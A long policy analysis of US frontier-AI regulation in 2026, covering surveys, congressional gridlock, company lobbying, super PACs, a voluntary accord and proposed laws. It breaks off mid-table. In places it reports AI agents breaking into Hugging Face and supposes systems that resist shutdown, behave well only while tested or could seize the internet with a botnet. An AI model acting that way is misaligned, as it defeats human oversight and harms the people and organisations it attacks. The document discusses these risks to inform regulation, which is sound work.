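Lawmakers might also believe more in private than they say in public. An anonymous survey could reveal this, and one published in September 2026 comes fairly close. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

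The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. They collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026, mostly online, though 16 people answered in an interview. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees, typically with about ten years of service. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

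The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, a higher bar than most of the companies' definitions. The median respondent expected such systems in 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never arrive.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

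Some descriptions of these results overstate them. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as calling respondents "very confident" that AI will escape human control within ten years, which a median of 33% doesn't support. The report also highlights a finding that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people answered both of the questions behind that figure. Of those, 45%, or about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was too high, because they chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable one. Another 16% chose the same range for both.

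Even so, these are striking answers from people who have held senior posts, and they gave them before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Hardly any member of Congress had said such things in public by then. But the survey is poor evidence of a gap between what lawmakers believe and what they say in public, because most respondents were not members of Congress. Only 17% of those with government experience had ever worked in Congress, which is about 16 people, including staff and employees of support agencies. Of all respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Nobody compared respondents' answers with their public remarks.

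The written comments suggest that the respondents didn't consider themselves typical either. Their most common complaint was that the national security community was behind on the technology and underestimated how fast it was moving. One wrote that the community "does not yet feel the AGI". If they are right about their colleagues, the survey describes a well-informed minority, and much of the government's silence reflected what officials actually believed. To find out what lawmakers privately believe, someone would have to survey sitting members anonymously and compare the answers with their speeches.

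People who believe in the danger also don't necessarily support restraint. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of the respondents chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. A lawmaker who privately expected AGI by 2032 might still see no reason to regulate it.

### Whether voters care

Large majorities of Americans say they want controls when pollsters ask them directly, so a lack of voter interest may not explain why politicians have stayed quiet. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, before the summer's events. Of those surveyed, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 84% wanted Congress to make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control.

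Those questions asked people whether they agreed with a reasonable-sounding statement, which tends to inflate agreement, especially on subjects they have thought little about. The participants were also volunteers from online panels. In a harder test, the same survey had them choose between two policies, each described with its main drawback.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
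| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Support for a ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. The proposed ban was temporary, lasting until research proved such systems safe. Support for mandatory standards held up against both alternatives, and Republicans and Democrats differed by only a few points.

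Later polls with different wordings found broadly similar results. In the AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it. Lawmakers who feared that voters would punish them for supporting safety rules had little reason to.

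It is less clear whether voters would reward them. In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the pollsters prompted respondents to think about AI and did not make them give up anything for stricter guardrails. In an election, voters also weigh candidates' positions on taxes, immigration and abortion.

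Exit polls are a better guide to what people vote on. When pollsters asked voters in November to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Roughly nine in ten also called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

AI data centers were also a major factor, though for a much smaller majority. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one nearby. Fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to be the main reason. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 1,000 adults explained their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in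 15% and utility bills in 10%. General distrust of AI and its industry accounted for 13%.

People who worry about AI also mostly worry about risks other than human extinction. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, which is a large share for such a belief but smaller than the share for any of the other risks.

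Voters favour regulation, but other issues seem to matter more to them when they vote. A member of Congress could probably have either ignored superintelligence or taken it up without losing many votes. Voters are therefore a poor excuse for lawmakers' silence, though their priorities help explain why lawmakers were in no hurry to act.

### Gridlock, and waiting for a shock

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press in September 2026. Both chambers of Congress, and usually the president, must agree to pass a law, and party leaders decide which bills get a vote. In ordinary times, any of them can let a bill die with little public notice. A crisis draws public attention to delay and gives them a reason to compromise, as happened with the bank rescues of 2008 and the pandemic relief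 of 2020.

In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but little followed. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out in September that Congress hadn't managed to pass a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

Many lawmakers reacted to the shock in the summer of 2026, but Congress still passed nothing. The shock may have been too small, since the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and most people could ignore it, unlike a banking collapse or a pandemic. The politics also differed. In 2008 and 2020 the White House wanted a law and worked with the other party to get one. In September 2026 Trump called the effort to restrain AI a "conspiracy", partly out of concern about China, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who studied machine learning, thought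 Congress already had enough support for several AI bills, including one with a kill switch. He called it "very much a leadership issue". Beyer is a partisan witness, but his claim can't be disproved because none of the bills reached the House floor.

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for a disaster. The EU, California and New York had all adopted frontier AI rules before July 2026, so lawmakers can act on dangers that are still mostly predictions, at least where the people who control the agenda want to.

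### Which explanations hold up

The speed of the change in September 2026 helps show which explanations matter most. Legislators now had an incident to point to, warnings from inside the companies, and colleagues who were already talking about the subject. They hadn't gained technical staff that month, and they had no more to gain from preventing a disaster than before. This suggests that they had stayed silent mainly because they feared standing alone and didn't believe the companies meant what they said. The British campaign's figures support the same reading, though they are weaker evidence because the campaign reported them itself.

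Few offices had the time or expertise to discover the subject for themselves, so they had to hear about it from outside, through a briefing or a headline. Clark's argument that foresight goes unrewarded is plausible but has the least direct evidence of these explanations.

Congress has still passed no law, which none of this explains. The best-supported explanation is Trump's opposition and the House leadership's caution. Voters also seem to care more about other issues, which probably made it easier to wait. If Beyer is right, AI safety bills should begin to reach the floor once Democrats control the agenda in January 2027. If they don't, members' support for the bills was probably weaker than their September statements suggested.

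## Why AI companies have resisted rules, and why some now ask for them

Most large AI companies and their investors fought binding rules in 2024 and 2025 for commercial reasons. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies began asking for government oversight, though some critics think their reasons are still commercial.

### What rules would cost a developer

A company's best model usually stays ahead of its rivals' for only a few months, so even a short legal delay can make the company lose its lead. Companies faced this risk in mid-2026, when the federal government improvised controls. Officials imposed the export controls on Anthropic's two models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

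Customers also switch quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, helped by its programming tool Claude Code, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká*. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI took in $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion. OpenAI has cut prices to win back business customers.

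Both companies also depend on investors who expect fast growth. OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion in the autumn and got less than half. Soon after the midterm elections, Anthropic began marketing its shares at a valuation of at least $1.26 trillion. Anyone buying at that price is counting on years of better models, and a pause or a slow approval system could delay them.

Developers worry about liability because other people decide how to use a general-purpose model. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't take them back if someone uses them for an attack. Developers also have reason to worry about disclosure, since a detailed account of how they trained and tested a model could help competitors copy it. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by letting companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Amodei now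 proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would let them see far more than those documents contain.

Companies also object to having different laws in different states. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, argues that when Congress does nothing, California in effect governs 300 million Americans who never consented to its laws. Frazier also expects the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York acts to become outdated. The argument about democratic consent is serious, but the argument about the cost of complying with several laws is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state acts are so similar that a company complying with one already meets many of the others' requirements.

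### Why a company may refuse to slow down alone

A company's managers can believe that everyone should slow down and still have good reason to keep going. Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. Each cell in the table below shows A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
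| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

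A fine, *f*, for racing changes these payoffs. If the rival slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 − *f* by racing. If the rival races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 − *f* by racing. A therefore does better by slowing in both cases when *f* is greater than 1. So it isn't necessarily hypocritical for a company to race while asking for a law against racing.

But the real payoffs may be different. An executive who thinks that winning the race could end in disaster might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. That company would slow if it were sure its rival would too, since 3 is more than 2, and would race only if it expected the rival to race. It needs a way to check what the rival is doing more than it needs a fine. Similarly, experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed verification that a slowdown is really happening, under the same rules for everyone.

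Some restraint also benefits the company that exercises it. After its agents misbehaved, OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Agents that break into other companies create legal and commercial problems for their developer, whatever its rivals do. The table therefore describes such a short pause poorly, though it is more accurate for a slowdown lasting a year.

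### SB 1047 and the push to override the states

The biggest early fight was over California's SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to harm.

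OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the subject belonged to Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were. SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Newsom signed a year later, does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability.

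Much of the industry then tried to stop states from acting at all. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws, and the House of Representatives soon approved the ten-year ban on enforcing them. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article quoted by Quartz. He argued that AI might change the world within two years, and that without a federal plan the ban would leave the country with no state or national rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

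President Trump's order of December 2025 had the same goal. Besides creating the task force to sue states, it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department judged too burdensome.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI would still get a single set of national rules, but they would include safety duties. In *653 million in campaign contributions*, the campaign group Tech Oversight nevertheless counts OpenAI among the companies pushing for "blanket AI preemption". That description fits OpenAI's 2025 position better than its 2026 blueprint.

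### Lobbying

Companies reported spending a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, six large technology and AI companies were together paying 324 lobbyists, according to federal filings reviewed in Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

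Specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology giants, but their spending is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026), while Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Adding these third-quarter amounts to the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI from January to September.

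These totals don't show what the companies were asking for. Anthropic, which has been friendlier to safety rules, outspent OpenAI. Anthropic's filing covers chip export controls, a children's online safety bill and the cost of electricity for data centres. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Amba Kak, of the research group AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying as much for government support of their industry as against regulation.

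### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

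| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stricter safety rules |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

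*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes towards elections.

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Estimates of total spending also vary. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the sum of the two networks' figures. Part of the gap is probably spending on other races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the election for governor of Florida.

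The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees were angry about the campaign against Bores, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the network another $25 million. In the final weeks before the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost a seat that Republicans had expected to keep.

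Public First helped Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, win seats in the House. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Money can still help to block a law, which is easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 56, so they may need up to four Republican votes. But the network cannot count on every candidate it supported. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect, was one of them, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

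### The companies' change of position

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, when *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reprinted it in full, and 1,324 by early August (quoted in Willison 2026).

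The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the statement easy to sign for people who disagreed about whether it was time to do so. Nate Soares, who wants superintelligence banned, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to the recent hacking or to machines replacing humanity.

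Based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the statement, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it too. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the other chief executives agreed with the aim but not entirely on the method. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for them or for a waiver, and he committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

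The companies say they changed their position because they fear their own systems, and the Hugging Face break-in made that explanation easier to believe. They had other reasons too. By the summer of 2026, officials were already holding back models under unpublished rules, so avoiding regulation no longer meant the companies could release what they liked. In August the largest companies met officials at the White House to clear up the confusion, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A clear law can be easier to work under than unpredictable decisions. Most voters also wanted controls, which made open opposition politically damaging.

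### What the accord with Trump requires

The accord that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September creates no new legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

1. monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons;
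2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. give an independent committee of the board oversight of all this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the four steps into law. It contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The four steps don't limit how fast a company may develop its models.

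Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

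The accord may have some indirect force. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and it might pursue one that falsely claimed in public to have independent audits. But that would depend on what the company claimed and whether the commission was willing to act.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees, but critics of the AI companies use the term for a plan by the leading firms to get rules that shut out their rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. In September 2026, Sacks asked why the companies needed the government at all when they could agree not to build superintelligence. He wrote that making their preferred regulations a condition of restraint would look like blackmail.

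Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to dominant firms asking to bend competition law and set terms for everyone else, and called the result "a cartel by any other name". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused AI companies of talking up security dangers because they planned to sell security products.

The leading firms' positions only partly match what we would expect if they mainly wanted to shut out competitors. In that case, we would expect them to favour rules that cost small companies the most, such as licences and audits that companies of every size must pay for. We would also expect them to favour limits on publishing weights and permission to coordinate among themselves, and to dislike exemptions for small companies. The market leader would be the keenest supporter of these policies.

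| Company | Has supported or proposed | Has opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047 after amendment, though cautiously; SB 53; antitrust waivers | The ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Federal preemption in 2025; a federal version of state safety laws in 2026 | SB 1047 |
| Google | An industry-wide standards body, proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis | SB 1047 |
| Meta | The voluntary accord | SB 1047 |

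In 2024 OpenAI, then the best-known AI developer, opposed SB 1047, the strictest bill under consideration. Anthropic, which came to support the bill, was a much smaller company at the time. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, notes that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he was in a position to impose any. The bills Anthropic backed would also cost start-ups almost nothing. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53, like New York's act, puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

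The charge is stronger against the proposals of 2026. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders by September, would keep their lead. An antitrust waiver would let them negotiate the terms of the slowdown. Under Hassabis's proposal, an industry body working with federal agencies would develop tests that its members' competitors might later have to pass. Smaller labs were already unhappy in August that the federal rules were private. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A crackdown would protect the public if the copied model were dangerous, but it would protect Anthropic's sales even if the copy were harmless.

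Anthropic replies that it has never advocated a ban on models with published weights. When Huang said that Amodei wanted to control the whole industry, Amodei called the claim an "outrageous lie". One answer to Sacks is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because a private promise not to build superintelligence would be hard to check and each company would gain by breaking it. Altman's willingness to start without an exemption weakens that answer a little, because it suggests the companies can do more on their own than Amodei implied.

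The companies' positions look more like ordinary self-interest than a plan to exclude small rivals. OpenAI opposed state rules while it could hope to avoid them. Once three states had passed them, it asked for a national version, which would add little to what it already has to do. Anthropic's position is harder to explain this way, because it supported rules before it had to. How the companies respond to the terms of any antitrust waiver would be a better test of their motives than their past positions. Congress could limit the waiver to safety measures, require officials to attend the talks and let small developers take part. A company that wanted a cartel would have more reason to resist those conditions than one that wanted only to slow down safely.

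## The case for binding rules before superintelligence exists

Supporters of early rules argue that governments need years to build a regulator and might get no second chance if a superintelligent system went badly wrong. Their argument doesn't require certainty that one would. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out this view in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a series of replies to people who had told him not to worry.

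### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligent system that people couldn't control might do harm that nobody could undo, up to human extinction.
2. The company that built it would not bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up.
4. Once such a system exists, it may be too late to correct a missing or badly written rule.

If these premises are true, a government that waits for proof of the danger may not get it until the disaster happens, so it should have binding rules in force beforehand. The premises don't establish which rules it should adopt or how much cost is acceptable.

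In support of the first premise, Bengio points out that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people behaves as its developers intend. A system could also come to resist being switched off, even if nobody wanted it to, because it can't finish its task once it is off. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction at 5%. He considers such figures a serious signal, though not enough to base policy on.

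Delay can do irreversible harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bengio would accept a slightly later cure for cancer in exchange for better control of the risks. Extinction would be worse than a late cure, which would still help everyone born afterwards. But the smaller the chance of extinction, the harder it is to justify the deaths a delay would cause.

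The second premise is about what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no say in the decision. Bengio's examples are fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. AI executives and their shareholders collect the profits while the whole world shares the danger, though the executives would also die in an extinction. Bengio thinks developers in that position easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. Lawsuits only partly correct this, because a court can't collect more than a company is worth and no courts would survive the worst outcomes.

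On the third premise, Bengio says that legislation and treaties take many years, if not decades. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Even after Congress passes a law, companies get time to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give large developers a year to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit. If Congress had passed it on the day it was introduced, those duties would begin in July 2027.

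Governments can move faster in an emergency. In June 2026, federal officials withdrew two Anthropic models from the public without any new law, but the companies then complained that they couldn't tell what the rules were. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued in July that without groundwork, governments would either fail to coordinate or have to coordinate by much worse means.

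The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Legislatures normally fix bad laws by trial and error, closing loopholes after companies find them. Bengio doubts that we would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence, which could be better than the best legal team at obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. He expects the same problem with a developer's own instructions. Safety rules work well when a system can easily reach its goal within them, but otherwise its search for a solution is likely to turn up a loophole.

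This argument assumes that the first serious failure will come from a system too strong to correct. OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Congress had time to respond. If failures get worse gradually, lawmakers can learn from each one. Amodei fears they will get worse quickly. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

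Two papers published in *Science* in 2024 argued for acting early. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked governments for rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached stated abilities and relax if progress slowed. Such a law could be passed years before the danger arose and would impose little burden if it never did. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio, warned that a capable enough agent that plans over long periods might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over. They concluded that governments should not let developers build such agents.

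### When acting early is worth the cost

Even someone who accepts all four premises has to ask whether a particular law should come now or later. One way to compare the two is the timing inequality, under which a government should act early when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *V*

- *L* is the loss if the dangerous system does its harm.
- *q* is the chance that the rule prevents that loss.
- *p* is the chance that the system arrives when an early law would be in force and a later one would not.
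- *C* is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that it delays.
- *V* is the value of what the government would learn by waiting.

The chance *p* is smaller than the chance that superintelligence ever arrives, because acting early helps only if superintelligence arrives after the early law is ready and before a later one would be. If it came next month, neither law would be ready, and if it came in forty years, the later law would work just as well.

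Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 1,000, *q* is 0.2, *C* is 20 and *V* is 15. If *p* is 0.24, the expected benefit of acting early is 0.24 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 48, which is more than *C* + *V* = 35, so the government should act. If *p* is 0.12, the benefit is only 24 and it should wait. The two sides balance when *p* is 0.175. The decision therefore depends heavily on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, which a later section examines. But halving *q* has the same effect as halving *p*, so even someone who is sure that superintelligence is close should reject a law that is very unlikely to work.

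Each group of opponents disputes a different variable. People who want to wait for clearer evidence think *V* is large. People who prioritize present harms tend to think *p* is tiny. Those who worry about China would add the danger of a rival's lead to *C*. Supporters of a ban think *q* is close to zero for anything milder than a ban.

Nobody can measure *p*. The economist Charles Manski has studied how to make decisions when the data needed to estimate a single probability are missing. One approach he has studied is to consider every plausible value and choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most you could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose all we know is that *p* lies between 0.12 and 0.24. The maximum regret is 35 − 24 = 11 for acting early and 48 − 35 = 13 for waiting, so acting early is slightly better. But if *p* could be as low as 0.05,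 the maximum regret for acting early rises to 25 and waiting is better. With this method, policymakers would argue about the range of plausible values instead of the best estimate.

The inequality is also useless if *L* is infinite, because then any chance of the loss would justify any precaution, however burdensome. Critics make this objection when they compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Bengio replies that 5% is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make the wager suspicious, and that many finite losses are bad enough to justify precautions. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how large *L* is.

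A government can also learn from a rule while it is in force, which makes waiting less valuable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends developing safety practices the way software companies develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature methods. But he was writing about companies' voluntary commitments, and laws are harder to revise. Amodei warns, from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that a rigid list of requirements written in advance could put 95% of the compliance effort into things that matter very little. This is a good reason to let a regulator update the law's technical details.

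### Amodei's proposals, June to November 2026

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. His June plan, modelled on aircraft certification, would require tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects, could run the tests. Bengio had suggested something similar in 2024, with non-profit evaluators competing to design better tests.

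Amodei would let the government block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism. He would also require developers to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. He adds that later systems may be more like nuclear material than aircraft and need tougher controls.

The comparison with aircraft fails in an important way, because engineers know how much force a wing must withstand and can test it to destruction, while there is no agreed way to show that a model is safe. If Cohen and his colleagues are right that capable agents could recognize a test and behave differently during it, tests would also become less reliable for the models that most need them.

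In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposal. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Illinois act uses the same figures, so Anthropic's proposed threshold wasn't unusually high.

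By then Amodei also wanted to slow AI development. In his September essay, he argues that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

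Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them, and they amount to the following:

1. A company must assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies must test frontier models, and the government can block a model it judges unsafe.
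3. Outside evaluators must work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
5. A company must meet safety thresholds before it advances its models further.

These principles would close a large gap in the June plan, which gave the government power only over releases. The November version would also let the government block training and internal use, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

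The fourth and newest principle concerns the use of AI to develop AI. Companies have used AI in small ways to improve their models for years, for example to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, Amodei thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A law has to draw a line somewhere between these uses. He proposes keeping a new model out of AI research for a fixed period while people examine it, and an agency could make that period much longer. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

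Anthropic has said it will adopt a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most detailed attempt so far to write early rules into federal law. Its duties increase with the developer's size. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

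| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
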